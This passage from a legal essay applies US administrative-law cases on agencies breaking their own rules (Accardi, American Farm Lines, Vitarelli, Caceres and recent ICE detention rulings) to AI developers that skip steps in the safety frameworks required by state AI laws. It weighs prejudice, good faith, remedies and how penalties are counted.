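The leading case on relaxed rules is the U.S. Supreme Court's *American Farm Lines v. Black Ball Freight Service* (1970). It involved the Interstate Commerce Commission, which had also set the sugar rates in *Arizona Grocery*. American Farm Lines, a federation of farm cooperatives, wanted to carry freight by road for the Department of Defense. Congress let the Commission grant temporary permission without a hearing if the need was urgent and no existing carrier could meet it.

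Under the Commission's rules, the customer had to support such an application with a statement containing at least 11 items of information. Item 8 was whether the customer had tried to get the service from existing carriers, when, and with what result. Item 9 was the names and addresses of the carriers that had failed or refused to provide it, and their reasons. The Defense Department described delays in the existing service in its statement but gave no dates and no complete list of carriers. The Commission granted permission anyway. Rival carriers sued, and a lower court cancelled the decision because the Commission had not enforced its own rules.

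The U.S. Supreme Court reversed that ruling. Justice Douglas wrote that an agency may relax procedural rules "adopted for the orderly transaction of business" when justice requires it, and that courts should interfere only if the complaining party shows "substantial prejudice". He distinguished the earlier cases by the purpose of their rules. The rules in *Vitarelli* protected an employee against otherwise unlimited power, and those in *Accardi* and *Yellin* required somebody to exercise independent judgment. The 11 items, by contrast, were "mere aids" that helped the Commission collect information. Listing every carrier would have been a huge job because the department shipped so much freight. The rivals had also filed replies that filled about 156 printed pages, so the missing details had evidently not prevented them from objecting.

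Three justices dissented. Justice Brennan thought items 8 and 9 mattered, whether or not they gave anybody a procedural benefit, because they required the information the Commission needed to decide the main issue of whether existing carriers could do the job. The department had complained about carriers it did not name, without explaining what it had done to get better service from them. Brennan also pointed out that the Commission had argued that the department's statement satisfied the rules, and had never claimed to be waiving them.

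Brennan seems right that these items were central to the decision. The majority's best answer is that Congress wanted temporary permits issued quickly and that the Commission had other evidence on the same point. The ruling is therefore easier to defend as letting an agency sometimes accept a substitute for the information its rules require than as a general permission to ignore any rule that helps it decide.

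If a judge applied the majority's distinction to AI developers, very little of the compliance duty would be left. Almost everything in a safety framework is an aid to the company's own decisions, and the developer could relax every rule of this kind. Evaluations and internal reviews, for example, inform the company without giving outsiders a right to be heard.

Suppose, for example, that a framework requires the head of security to sign a form before each release, and one day nobody collects the signature. The signature may be only housekeeping. But if the company added it so that a senior person outside the product team would confirm that thieves could not easily copy the model, the rule protects the public, even though no member of the public will ever see the form. Brennan's approach handles this better because its test is whether the step supplies something important to the decision.

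*California SB 53* (2025) also fits Brennan's approach. It requires frameworks to cover pre-release review and the internal governance that ensures the company carries out its processes. A developer cannot easily dismiss these steps as private office routine when the statute lists them. The law's findings also state that collective safety "will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care".

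Another difference is that the Commission was excusing somebody else, while a developer that skips a step in its framework is excusing itself. The Commission let a customer leave out some paperwork, and Congress had given it discretion over how to handle urgent applications. None of the three state laws gives a developer the power to excuse itself. A developer could write that power into its framework as a condition on its promises, but outsiders could then read the condition and object to it.

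The statutes contain no exemption for trivial breaches either. California law prohibits only "materially" false or misleading statements and requires a published justification only for a "material" change to a framework, but the duty to comply has no such qualifier. Read literally, that duty makes a missing signature a breach even if the signature was purely administrative. The developer's protection is that the Attorney General can decide not to sue and that the size of any penalty depends on the violation's severity.

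The sixth evaluation in the example is clearly more than housekeeping. The committee needed to know whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon, and the other five evaluations tested for different dangers. The company would have a better argument if one of those five had measured nearly the same ability, because the committee would then have had most of the missing information in another form. The majority took roughly that view of what the Commission had.

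### Breaches that made no difference

The rival carriers lost partly because they could not show prejudice. Courts disagree about when a person has to show it, most clearly in deportation cases.

Rafael Montilla, a citizen of the Dominican Republic, had lived lawfully in the United States since 1973. The government tried to deport him over a cocaine conviction. The immigration service's rules required the judge to tell him that he could have a lawyer at his own expense, and to make him state "then and there" whether he wanted one. Montilla replied that he did not know what to do. The judge gave him about two weeks to decide, then went ahead with the hearing without asking again. The Board of Immigration Appeals decided that Montilla had given up his right to a lawyer, and that he would have needed to show prejudice even if he had not.

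The Second Circuit, in *Rafael Montilla v. Immigration and Naturalization Service* (1991), ordered a new hearing without asking whether a lawyer would have helped. Montilla only had to show that the rule was meant to benefit him and that the agency had broken it. The court reasoned that sending such cases back encourages agencies to comply, and that careless observance of the rules raises the possibility of favouritism. It added that a prejudice test would force judges to weigh the whole case in hindsight and guess whether the agency would have decided differently.

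Three years later, the Second Circuit narrowed this rule in *Trevor A. Waldron v. Immigration and Naturalization Service* (1994). Waldron, who came from Trinidad, faced deportation over two marijuana convictions, and nobody had told him that he could contact his country's consulate. The court first ruled for him, then withdrew that opinion and ruled against him. It held that a breach leads automatically to a new hearing only if the rule protects a fundamental right derived from the Constitution or a federal statute, such as the right to a lawyer. If the agency created the right itself, the person must show prejudice. Otherwise, the court thought, the immigration authorities would have to rehear an unworkable number of cases.

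The burden on the authorities is a real concern, but the distinction fits poorly with the Accardi doctrine, which covers even rules that agencies were free not to make. Under *Waldron*, those voluntary rules are the ones an agency can break without consequence unless somebody proves harm. Accardi's right to an independent decision by the Board came from regulations, and the Supreme Court did not require him to show that the Board would have let him stay if it had decided independently.

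The Third Circuit, which covers Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, has taken a similar approach. *Leslie v. Attorney General* (2010) concerned a Jamaican man who told an immigration judge that he could not afford a lawyer. According to the law review article *Tried and (Inherently) Prejudiced* (2022), the judge did not tell him about free legal services, although a rule required it. The court sent the case back without requiring proof of prejudice, because the rule protected the right to a lawyer.

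In November 2022 the same court limited *Leslie* in *Johan Manuel Gonzalez Aquino v. Attorney General United States of America*. Gonzalez Aquino's immigration judge had used legal jargon without explaining it, and she could see him over the video link but he could not see her. The court said that "no harm, no foul" is usually good law, and held that judges should presume prejudice only for "structural" errors that necessarily make a proceeding unfair, such as denying someone a lawyer or an unbiased judge. The errors Gonzalez Aquino alleged were not structural, and he could not show that they had affected the result. The Third Circuit later cited both decisions as good law.

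The reasoning in *Gonzalez Aquino* depends largely on what a court can find out afterwards. If a judge fails to invite someone to present evidence, that person can tell the appeals court what the evidence was, and the court can consider whether it would have mattered. It is much harder to assess the effect of not having a lawyer, because a lawyer might have changed how the person presented the entire case.

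The Ninth Circuit has more often required proof of prejudice. In *United States v. Cerda-Pena*, it repeated that a breach of immigration regulations invalidates a deportation only if the regulation was meant to benefit the person and the breach caused prejudice. The Second Circuit explained in *Waldron* that the 1979 decision behind this test asked whether the breach had "potentially affected the outcome". That is easier to prove than that the person would have won. The Ninth Circuit (2020) later refused to presume prejudice when immigration officers had broken a regulation in arresting someone without a warrant, and sent the case back for the agency to consider whether there was any.

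These courts disagree less than their language suggests. *Tried and (Inherently) Prejudiced* counts the Ninth Circuit among five circuits that do not require proof of prejudice when an immigrant has to go through a deportation hearing without a lawyer. For less important rules, the person complaining will usually need some evidence that the breach mattered.

### Prejudice when the danger is a rare disaster

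The deportation cases involve a person whose own case might have turned out differently. A state Attorney General's suit against an AI developer involves no such person, and the statutes do not require the state to prove harm. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" of a disaster, so a developer has duties long before a disaster happens. The law preserves a developer's right to argue that another person or factor was responsible for an alleged harm, but that argument does not answer the claim that the company skipped a step in its own framework.

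A court that demanded proof of actual harm would excuse almost every breach. Suppose that skipping an evaluation raises the chance of a disaster from one in 10,000 to one in 1,000. That is a serious increase when the disaster could kill dozens of people or more. Yet 999 times out of 1,000 there is no disaster, and the company can truthfully say that nobody got hurt. In the remaining case, harm can be proved only after the disaster, when a ruling can do little for the victims.

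A better test would be whether the skipped step could have changed the decision to release the model. This is based on the Ninth Circuit's idea of a breach that potentially affected the outcome, with the company's decision as the outcome. A judge could apply it soon after the breach, without waiting to see whether anything went wrong.

In the example, whether the breach was harmless depends on what the company would have done with the sixth result. The company may have already decided, as a precaution, to treat the model as dangerous in biology and put in place every safeguard its framework requires for such a model. In that case, unless the framework has a higher danger level, even a bad result would have changed nothing, and the breach is close to harmless. But if the company left those safeguards out because it expected a reassuring result, a bad one should have stopped the release.

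If the company runs the sixth evaluation three weeks late and gets a reassuring result, that result is good evidence about the model and bears on how severe the violation was. But it does not show that the company had adequate grounds for the release when it made the decision. The test for whether the breach was harmless should therefore consider the results that were possible on the day of the release.

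The Second Circuit's objection to guessing in hindsight is a serious problem for this test, because most of the evidence about what the company would have done comes from the company. Its executives have an obvious reason to say they would have released the model anyway. But an executive who testifies that no result could have changed the decision comes close to admitting that the evaluation was a formality. The fairest solution is probably to presume that a promised evaluation could have mattered and let the company prove otherwise from its records.

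Some breaches should never be excused as harmless. Experts can run a missing evaluation later, much as an appeals court can look at evidence that a judge failed to invite, but nobody can reliably reconstruct what a safety committee that never met would have noticed. In a 1980 decision that the Second Circuit quoted in *Montilla*, the Board of Immigration Appeals thought a court could treat a breach as prejudicial if an agency had created "an entire procedural framework" to ensure fairness and then failed to follow it. By analogy, a company that ran none of its six evaluations should not be able to argue that it would have released the model anyway.

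Under the current statutes, failing to comply with a framework is a violation whether or not the failure made any difference. The test therefore doesn't affect whether the company broke the law, but it could help a judge decide how severe the violation was and how large the penalty should be.

Illinois comes closest to having a filter for harmless breaches. Its General Assembly asks auditors about substantial compliance and material deviations, so an auditor could reasonably leave a missing signature out of the report but would have to include a missing evaluation for biological weapons. However, this wording applies to the audit report and does not limit the Attorney General's power to sue.

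### Breaking a rule for a good reason

The D.C. Circuit's *Reuters Limited v. Federal Communications Commission* (1986) concerned an agency that broke its rules to be fair. In August 1983 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) began accepting new applications for certain microwave radio channels. Reuters applied for one channel in each of 13 cities. The FCC's rules let it grant a licence once 30 days had passed, and it granted all 13 on September 23. That same day a competitor, Associated Information Services, submitted 39 applications for the same cities to the wrong office. They reached the correct office, in Gettysburg, five days later.

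Associated protested that the FCC had announced a 60-day period for competing applications. The FCC decided that it had followed its rules but accepted that its announcement had been misleading. It therefore took the licences back from Reuters so that Associated could compete for them.

The appeals court ordered the FCC to honour the licences. Judge Starr called the FCC's effort to reach a just result "understandable", but wrote that courts cannot approve "ad hoc departures" from an agency's rules "even to achieve laudable aims". He thought such departures would destroy the orderliness and predictability that people expect of lawful administration. The FCC also could not get deference for its reading of the rules, because under that reading Reuters was entitled to the licences.

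This was hard on Associated, which had relied on what the FCC told it, although it had also sent its applications to the wrong place and missed a deadline for asking the FCC to reconsider. The decision seems to conflict with *American Farm Lines*, in which an agency could relax its rules when justice required. The two are easier to reconcile if one considers whom the exception harmed. Reuters lost 13 licences it already held, which is substantial prejudice, while the trucking companies could not show that the missing details had harmed them.

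In the five-of-six example, the company's best reason for releasing early was a launch date. Suppose instead that criminals are exploiting flaws in hospital software, and the new model is much better than older ones at finding and fixing those flaws. If the company waits three weeks for the sixth evaluation, some hospitals may have to turn patients away. Releasing early might be the right choice on balance, but a court following the D.C. Circuit's reasoning would still call it a breach.

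The strict approach makes sense for developers too. A framework is useful to outsiders largely because they can learn from it what the company will do with a dangerous model, and a company in a competitive market can nearly always find a laudable reason to release early. A developer can also plan for emergencies by including a narrow exception in its framework. If it has not, the New York court's answer to the commissioner in *Severino* seems right, and the company should change the rule openly instead of ignoring it.

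*Reuters* is an imperfect analogy because the court was protecting a company that had already received something valuable under the rules. No one outside an AI developer holds anything like a licence that depends on the sixth evaluation. A judge might also feel that a developer that broke its framework to rescue hospitals deserves a smaller penalty than one that did so to meet a launch date. The statutes leave some room for this, though they mention the severity of the violation but not the developer's motives.

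### Honest mistakes and the good-faith exception

Courts usually give little weight to the fact that an agency broke a rule by honest mistake. The Second Circuit did not require Montilla to prove that the immigration judge had acted in bad faith. In *Caceres*, however, the Supreme Court gave weight to the tax investigators' good faith when it refused to exclude their evidence.

The state AI laws mention good faith, but on its face this language does not cover a developer's honest failure to follow its framework. The California Legislature limited the exception for reasonable, good-faith statements to "this subdivision", which is the one that bans false or misleading statements. The duty to follow the framework is in a different subdivision, which has no such exception.

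New York and Illinois placed their exceptions the same way. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, describes the Illinois exception as a limited "safe harbor" for statements.

The penalty provisions support this reading. The California Legislature listed making a forbidden statement and failing to comply with a framework as separate violations. If it wrote a good-faith exception for the first but not the second, a court will normally assume that it intended the difference. The difference also makes sense, because developers have to publish a good deal about risks that nobody understands well, and penalties for every honest error would push them to say as little as possible. Keeping a commitment to complete six evaluations before a release involves much less guesswork.

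A developer's best reply would probably rely on the phrase "due care" in the California findings. The phrase comes from negligence law, under which people who take reasonable precautions are not liable for every accident, so the developer could argue that the Legislature wanted reasonable effort and did not expect perfection. This argument is weak, because the sentence containing the phrase concerns how developers build and release models in general, and a statement of purpose cannot easily add an exception that the duty itself lacks. It is weaker still for evaluations that must come before a release, since a developer that runs into trouble can almost always avoid a breach by delaying the release.

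The exception for statements is also narrower than the words "good faith" suggest, because the statement must have been reasonable as well. If the company in the example publishes a safety report with its new model, the result under the California law would depend on what the report said about the evaluations and why:

| What the company's report says | Ban on false statements | Compliance duty |
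|---|---|---|
| It completed five of the six evaluations | No breach | Breach |
| It completed all six, because a normally reliable internal record wrongly showed the sixth as done | Probably no breach, since the statement was honest and reasonable | Breach |
| It completed all six, because the writers sincerely assumed so and nobody checked | Probably a breach, since the statement was honest but careless | Breach |
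| It completed all six, although the writers knew that this was false | Breach | Breach |

A company that fully discloses the missing evaluation therefore still breaks the law, and its report gives the Attorney General the evidence. Not mentioning the evaluation would also be risky, because the summary of risk assessments that California law requires could be misleading if it covered five evaluations and left out the sixth.

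## What happens after a breach: court orders and civil penalties

If an agency released a model after completing only five of six promised evaluations, a court would normally cancel the release and make the agency decide again. The state AI laws provide for civil penalties instead, so a company that did the same may have to pay while its model stays on the market.

### A dismissal with no effect

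The U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Vitarelli v. Seaton* (1959) clearly illustrates the usual remedy for an agency's breach. William Vitarelli was an educator working for the Interior Department in Palau. In March 1954 the department suspended him, mainly over his "sympathetic association" in the early 1940s with three people it linked to the Communist Party. No statute protected his job, so the Secretary of the Interior could have dismissed him without giving a reason. But the Secretary chose to cite national security, and a departmental order set a procedure for security dismissals.

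The department broke that order in at least three ways. The charges had to be as specific as security allowed, but at the hearing officials questioned Vitarelli about people, organisations and years that the charges never mentioned. Questions had to be relevant, but officials asked how often he had voted for particular politicians, and asked a witness whether he was religious. The security officer also used information from an informant he named but never called, so Vitarelli could not cross-examine the informant. The department presented no evidence for its charges and dismissed him that September.

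All nine justices agreed that the dismissal had no legal effect. Five of them held that Vitarelli should get his job back, subject to "any lawful exercise" of the Secretary's power to dismiss him later. The Secretary could therefore have reinstated him and then fired him without a reason.

The other four justices thought the Secretary had already done this. In October 1956, while Vitarelli's lawsuit was under way, the department had given him a new dismissal notice, backdated to 1954, that left out the reason. Justice Frankfurter argued that an employer who tells someone "I fired you last week" does not want that person at work tomorrow. He would have treated the new notice as a valid dismissal from 1956 onward, though it could not take away the rights Vitarelli had built up in the previous two years. Justice Harlan, for the majority, replied that the department had issued the notice only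 to clean up its records and end the lawsuit. The Secretary had described it as relief for Vitarelli.

Frankfurter described more accurately what the department wanted, but the majority's approach prevents an agency from fixing a faulty procedure by relabelling the old decision. The agency has to make a new decision, and somebody has to take responsibility for it. The department could therefore still dismiss Vitarelli, but not by calling him a security risk after an unfair hearing.

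### Detained at a check-in

Accardi petitioned for habeas corpus, as the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Kentucky pointed out in a 2025 immigration detention case. Federal courts heard many such cases in 2025 and 2026. They typically involved people whom the government had ordered to leave the country but had released under an order of supervision, which sets conditions such as regular check-ins with Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). ICE may revoke the release and detain the person again, but its regulations require it to give its reasons and promptly hold an informal interview at which the person can respond.

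In May 2025, a federal court in western New York ordered Ceesay's release from detention because ICE had broken these rules and denied him due process. RFK Human Rights' *Challenging Revocation of Orders of Supervision through Habeas Corpus* (2025), a guide for lawyers, reported that several courts had already adopted the same reasoning. By February 2026, four men detained in Louisiana could list at least 25 similar cases from the previous six months. The U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Louisiana (2026) granted their petition and said the list was far from complete.

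Some judges relied directly on *Accardi*. In *Htoo v. Noem* (2026), the petitioner had complied with his order of supervision and never received notice that ICE had revoked it. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota cited *Accardi* and granted his petition because ICE had violated its own regulations.

Others relied more on the Constitution. In *Funes Gamez v. Francis*, Judge Paul Engelmayer (2025) accepted that an agency does not violate due process merely by breaking its own rules. But he thought the rules in this case provided the minimum that due process requires: notice and a chance to respond.

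Helen Funes, a Honduran, arrived for a check-in in Manhattan on September 8, 2025, with her lawyer and her two-year-old son, a U.S. citizen. An officer told her ICE was going to detain her. When she and her lawyer asked why, he answered that there was a new president and that anybody with a final removal order would be detained. ICE later denied this was the reason and said it had obtained her passport and could now deport her.

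Funes learned the official reason that night, when the officer slid a written notice into her cell. By then she had no phone and no access to her lawyer. The notice dated her removal order to 2024 instead of 2004, and ICE had not shown that the official who signed the notice had authority to revoke her release. ICE flew her to Louisiana the next day without interviewing her. In an interview, she could have said that an immigration judge had granted asylum to her husband and daughter earlier that year.

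ICE argued that even if it had broken the rules, the court should order it to issue a proper notice and hold the interview while keeping Funes in custody. Engelmayer disagreed, writing that habeas corpus traditionally leads to release and that it was "unknown and unknowable" whether ICE would have detained her if it had listened to her first. He ordered ICE to free her by noon the next day but refused to bar it from detaining her again, since it could lawfully do so if it followed the rules.

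The U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire reached a similar result in *Mejia v. US Immigration and Customs Enforcement and Removal Operations* (2026). Jeremias Mejia, also from Honduras, had been on an order of supervision since 2005. ICE detained him at a check-in in March 2026, and a day later gave him a notice whose only explanation was that "the purposes of release have been served". In court, the government said more specifically that he had lost a temporary protection from deportation. The judge held that Mejia should have had that information in time to prepare an answer. She also found no evidence that the official who signed the notice had the power to revoke his release, and ordered ICE to free him within 24 hours under his previous conditions. The government appealed in June.

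These orders are more favourable to the person than Accardi's was, because he won only a hearing. As in *Vitarelli*, the court restores the position from before the unlawful decision, and the agency may then decide again. Engelmayer's choice mattered because ICE's proposal would have kept Funes in detention while the agency corrected its own mistake.

### Courts that refused release

Luc Quy Tran had a weaker case. He came from Vietnam as a child, and an immigration judge ordered his removal after he committed murder. ICE released him under supervision in 2003 because it could not send him back to Vietnam, then detained him again in December 2025, planning to send him to Mexico. He challenged his detention in the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida in *Tran v. Warden, Florida Soft Side South Detention Center* (2026). He argued under the Accardi doctrine that a junior official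 had signed the notice, that nothing relevant had changed since 2003, and that ICE had skipped the interview.

The judge found no breach. The regulation governing Tran's case did not limit who could sign, ICE's notes recorded an interview on the day it detained him, and the choice of Mexico was itself a change. The notice cited the wrong regulation, but the judge treated this as a typing error because the notice still told Tran that ICE was detaining him to deport him.

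The judge added that Tran would have lost even if ICE had made a procedural mistake, because habeas corpus was "not a penalty for bureaucratic typos" and the lawsuit had now given Tran the chance to respond that he said he had missed. The first reason is sound for a wrong citation, but the second is harder to accept for a missed interview. A court hearing is a poor substitute for that interview because an ICE official with the right authority has discretion to let someone stay free, while the judge himself said that his review of ICE's judgment had to be highly deferential.

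The U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire refused relief in *Cardona Lopez v. Luna* (2026), where ICE had done what the rules required. ICE had revoked a man's release because of a drunk-driving conviction. On the day of his arrest, it gave him a notice listing the conviction's date, court and docket number, and an interview, in which he declined to speak. The judge contrasted this with the one-line notice in Mejia's case.

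Another New Hampshire case shows that a new review may not change the outcome. ICE reviewed Bersain Perez De Leon's immigration detention in May 2025 and did not plan to do so again until May 2026 (U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire, 2026). He argued that the regulations required another review after 180 days. The court ordered a further review but not his release. ICE reviewed the case and decided to keep him in detention, and the court dismissed his petition (*Perez De Leon v. Luna*, 2026).

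### Recordings that stayed in evidence

In *United States v. Caceres* (1979), the government admitted that tax investigators had broken their own rules, but the Supreme Court imposed no consequence.

The case began during an Internal Revenue Service (IRS) audit in March 1974, when a taxpayer named Caceres offered an IRS agent, Yee, $500 for a favourable result. He raised the idea again in January 1975. Under the IRS manual, agents needed Justice Department approval to use a hidden transmitter that let colleagues record a face-to-face conversation. If the conversation was less than 48 hours away, senior IRS officials could give emergency approval instead.

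Late in the afternoon of January 30, Caceres agreed to meet Yee at two o'clock the next day. At 8:15 a.m. on January 31, the IRS office in San Francisco telephoned Washington and got emergency approval to record the meeting. Caceres handed over $500 at the meeting and promised another $500 later. At a second meeting on February 6, which the IRS also recorded under emergency approval, he offered $2,000 more for help with two later tax returns. The Justice Department's approval arrived on February 11 and did not cover either meeting.

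When the government prosecuted Caceres for bribery, the lower courts excluded both recordings. They held that there was no real emergency because the IRS's own scheduling had created the time pressure. The government did not contest this in the Supreme Court, but argued that the jury should hear the recordings anyway.

The Supreme Court agreed by seven votes to two. Justice Stevens reasoned that courts have the clearest duty to enforce an agency's rule when the Constitution or a statute requires that rule. Neither required the rule in Caceres's case, since neither stops an agent from recording a conversation the agent takes part in. Caceres also could not have relied on the rule, because he did not know anyone was recording him. The breach made little difference, since the Justice Department would have approved the recordings if it had received the request sooner. Finally, the officials had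 honestly believed they faced an emergency, and their reading of the rule was not obviously wrong.

The remedy Caceres wanted also mattered. He asked the Court to exclude reliable evidence from a criminal trial, not to cancel an IRS decision. Courts exclude such evidence mainly to deter violations of constitutional rights. Stevens accepted that an agency's breach of its own rules might well justify cancelling its decision under the APA, and noted that the IRS could discipline officials who knowingly broke these rules. He also worried that strict enforcement would lead agencies to write fewer rules.

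The point about reliance is the least convincing part of the opinion. A rule about secret recording protects people who do not know they are being recorded, so none of them could show that they relied on the rule. The good faith of the officials and the near certainty of approval are better reasons for the result.

Most people whom a safety framework protects have never read it, so a reliance test would exclude nearly all of them too. But a state Attorney General suing for a penalty does not need to show that anybody relied on the framework. *Caceres* is also of limited use to a developer resisting a penalty, because the Court was deciding whether judges should add a sanction that no statute provided, and California's legislature has provided one. The developer could cite the case more plausibly if the state asked for something beyond the penalty, such as an order to withdraw the model.

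### A missed deadline and lost time

The Supreme Court also refused a far-reaching remedy in *Lyng v. Payne* (1986). Farmers with losses from floods in 1973 could apply for emergency government loans until April 2, 1974. Congress had made the terms more generous in January 1974, and a regulation required the loan agency to inform the news media about the new law. A group of farmers who missed the deadline sued more than two years later. An appeals court found that the agency had not given the media enough information and ordered it to reopen the loan program. The Supreme Court reversed.

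The U.S. Department of Justice's *Lyng v. Payne* brief opposed reopening the loan program. It argued that the deadline was a valid rule regardless of how well the agency had publicized the loans. It also argued that the loans were meant to help farmers recover from a recent disaster, so granting them more than ten years later would be a windfall. Finally, the brief used the Accardi doctrine against the farmers, arguing that a court that ordered the agency to ignore its deadline would not be making it follow its own rules.

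That last argument is clever but incomplete. Some of these farmers might have applied in time if the agency had publicized the loans properly. But nobody could reliably work out which ones so many years later, and reopening the program would have helped everyone who met its other conditions. A court is more likely to grant a remedy that corrects the particular breach.

People who win under the Accardi doctrine also usually receive no money for harm they have already suffered. Like the APA, habeas corpus does not provide damages. In an old passage that the government quoted against Funes, the Supreme Court described habeas as "not like an action to recover damages for an unlawful arrest". Funes spent about eleven weeks in detention, and the order that freed her gave her no compensation.

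### What it would mean to set aside a release

Although the state AI laws do not provide for cancelling a release, a state might seek it under a more general law.

When a court sets aside a decision, it restores the earlier situation. Before the unlawful decisions in their cases, Vitarelli was in his job and Funes was living with her family. Before a release, a model is unavailable to the public, so if a court set aside the release in the five-of-six example, the company would have to withdraw the model, run the sixth evaluation and have its safety committee decide again with all six results.

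The committee could approve the release a second time, just as ICE decided again to keep Perez De Leon in detention. But the committee would have less freedom than the officials in most of the agency cases. The Attorney General did not have to let Accardi stay, however well his new hearing went. A framework may forbid releasing a model above a certain danger threshold unless particular safeguards are in place. If the sixth evaluation put the model above that threshold, the company would break its framework again if it approved the release without those safeguards.

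Withdrawing the model would be a heavy remedy for failing to complete a three-week evaluation. By the time a court rules, thousands of businesses that did nothing wrong may have built products on the model. A court could instead suspend only new sales, or order the company to complete the evaluation while the model stays in use. Similarly, when cancelling an agency's decision would cause too much disruption, federal courts sometimes send it back for more work but leave it in effect.

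In the five-of-six example, an order tailored to the missing biological-weapons evaluation seems best. Until the result is known, the court could require the company to apply the safeguards that its framework prescribes for a model that is dangerous in biology. The company could keep selling the model for other uses, and the public would not bear the risk of the company's omission. Engelmayer's reasoning supports this by analogy. When nobody can know what the proper procedure would have led to, the party that skipped it should bear the burden of that uncertainty.

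### Whether a court could make such an order

California's Attorney General can also use the Unfair Competition Law, which allows courts to issue orders against unlawful business practices. Its remedies add to those in other statutes unless a statute expressly says otherwise. A developer would argue that the legislature chose civil penalties and that courts should not add to them, and judges often accept such arguments when a statute creates a new duty along with a specific remedy. But the word "only" in the AI law's penalty section limits who can recover the penalty and does not clearly rule out a court order under a different law.

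The state has already asked for an injunction, a court order to do or stop doing something, in its suit against OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. That suit may not depend on SB 53, so it may not settle whether a court can issue an injunction for a breach of a framework. It may still show how closely a California judge is willing to supervise an AI developer's testing and safeguards.

New York's Attorney General has a comparable general power to seek orders against businesses, but the illegality must be repeated or persistent. A company that skipped one evaluation on one model could argue that its conduct was neither, though this would be harder to argue if it routinely skipped that evaluation.

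The judge would also have to write an order that the company could follow, such as "Complete the sixth evaluation and submit the result to the safety committee within 30 days." An order to "comply with your framework" would add little to the statute and leave every dispute about the framework's wording open. A specific order would also be stronger than a penalty, because a company that ignored it would be in contempt of court and could face mounting fines until it obeyed.

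### When the weights are public

All of these orders depend on the developer still controlling the model. If customers can reach the model only through the developer's servers, the developer can switch it off or add a safeguard for everyone at once. If the developer has published the model's weights, anyone who downloaded them can keep running the model on their own computers and strip out its built-in safeguards. A court could order the developer to remove its copy and to ask hosting sites to remove theirs, but this would not affect private copies.

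Repeating the assessment could still be useful after such a release. If the sixth evaluation found that the model gave real help with biological weapons, governments and laboratories could prepare for that. But it would be too late to withhold the model.

In the detention cases, courts tried to guard against irreversible steps. The day after Funes sued, Engelmayer ordered ICE not to remove her from the country until he had ruled. In Mejia's case, a magistrate judge ordered ICE to give 72 hours' notice before moving him to another facility. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire, ICE learned of the order about an hour before his plane left for Louisiana and flew him there anyway. ICE could undo the transfer by flying him back, but an AI developer has no comparable way to recall model weights it has published.

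An Attorney General who wanted to stop a company from publishing a model's weights would therefore have to sue before the release. Accardi, Funes and Mejia knew what the government was doing to them and could go to court immediately, but outsiders will often learn about a missing evaluation only from the safety report published with the model, when it is too late. An employee who reported the omission a week earlier could make more difference than any later court order.

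### The penalty in proportion

California's maximum penalty of $1 million for a single violation is less than 0.2% of any large frontier developer's annual revenue. A company at the $500 million revenue threshold takes in $1 million in about seventeen and a half hours. For a company with $10 billion in revenue, the maximum is 0.01% of annual revenue, which it takes in every 53 minutes or so.

A more useful comparison is between the penalty and what a company could gain from the breach. Suppose a company at the threshold expects a new model to bring in a tenth of its revenue. Skipping the three-week evaluation would let it earn about $2.9 million sooner, almost three times the maximum penalty. If it also thought the state had a 50% chance of finding out and suing, its expected penalty would be at most $500,000.

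This comparison overstates the temptation somewhat. Only part of the revenue would be profit, and a company that delays a release by three weeks may win most of the same customers later. A lawsuit would also bring legal costs, demands for internal documents and bad publicity, and customers might be wary of a developer that had skipped a test for biological weapons. For many companies these consequences would probably matter more than the penalty itself. They would matter less to a company competing for a large contract that it could lose by delaying three weeks.

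The penalty also has little relation to the harm. SB 53 covers incidents that could cause more than $1 billion in damage, over a thousand times the $1 million maximum for one violation. The legislature presumably intended the penalty to help prevent a catastrophe rather than pay for one. It therefore has to make precautions cheaper than a breach, and $1 million may not do that for a company with billions in revenue. The $10 million maximum in the earlier version of the California bill would have been 2% of revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold.

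Civil penalties are also poorly suited to stopping a company that is determined to go ahead. Congress lets the Securities and Exchange Commission suspend a stock exchange that breaks its own rules, but the state AI laws contain no comparable power over a developer.

### How many violations

The real maximum depends on how a court counts violations. Suppose that a company skips two promised evaluations on each of four models and that each model is then on the market for 30 days. The possible totals are very far apart:

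| What counts as one violation | Violations | California maximum | Share of $500 million revenue | New York maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company's overall failure to follow its framework | 1 | $1 million | 0.2% | $1 million |
| Each model | 4 | $4 million | 0.8% | $10 million |
| Each skipped evaluation | 8 | $8 million | 1.6% | $22 million |
| Each day that each model is on the market | 120 | $120 million | 24% | $358 million |

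The New York figures are correct only if the higher maximum of $3 million applies to every violation after the first, even within the same lawsuit. A court might instead apply it only to a company that breaks the law again after losing an earlier case. The New York maximums would then be the same as California's.

If all of a company's breaches counted as a single violation, a company that had skipped an evaluation on one model would face no further penalty for skipping it on the next three, at least until the state sued. A company would still argue for this reading. The statute penalizes a developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework", and the company would say that it has one framework and has failed to comply with it once.

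It makes more sense to count violations by model when the framework promises to evaluate "every new model", because the company decides separately to release each one. Counting each skipped evaluation is also reasonable if the evaluations test for different dangers. A company that skips its tests for both biological weapons and cyberattacks leaves two risks unexamined, but a court that counts only models would treat it the same as a company that skipped only one of those tests.

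The case for counting each day as a separate violation is weaker. A company that promises to complete an evaluation before release breaks that promise once, on the day of the release. New York's legislature also set a daily fine for failing to file a disclosure statement, which suggests that it chose not to set one for frameworks. Counting days fits better with a continuing promise, such as a commitment to monitor a model for misuse for as long as customers can use it. Even then, a judge might hesitate to multiply a maximum of $1 million by the number of days unless the statute clearly called for it.

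If courts count each broken commitment as a separate violation, companies will have a reason to combine their commitments. A company that skips six evaluations could face six violations if its framework lists them separately, but might face only one if it promises "a suite of evaluations". The company with the more informative framework would then face the larger penalty for the same omission. A court could avoid this by counting the distinct dangers that the company failed to examine.

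## Changing the rule instead of following it

The Accardi doctrine binds an agency to a rule only while the rule is in effect, so an agency can escape the obligation by changing the rule first. Similarly, an AI developer that promises six evaluations and completes five has broken its safety framework, but it may not have if it first changed the promise to five. However, an agency usually has to go through a public process lasting a year or more to change a legislative rule, while a developer can amend its framework in an afternoon.

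### The regulation that stayed in force

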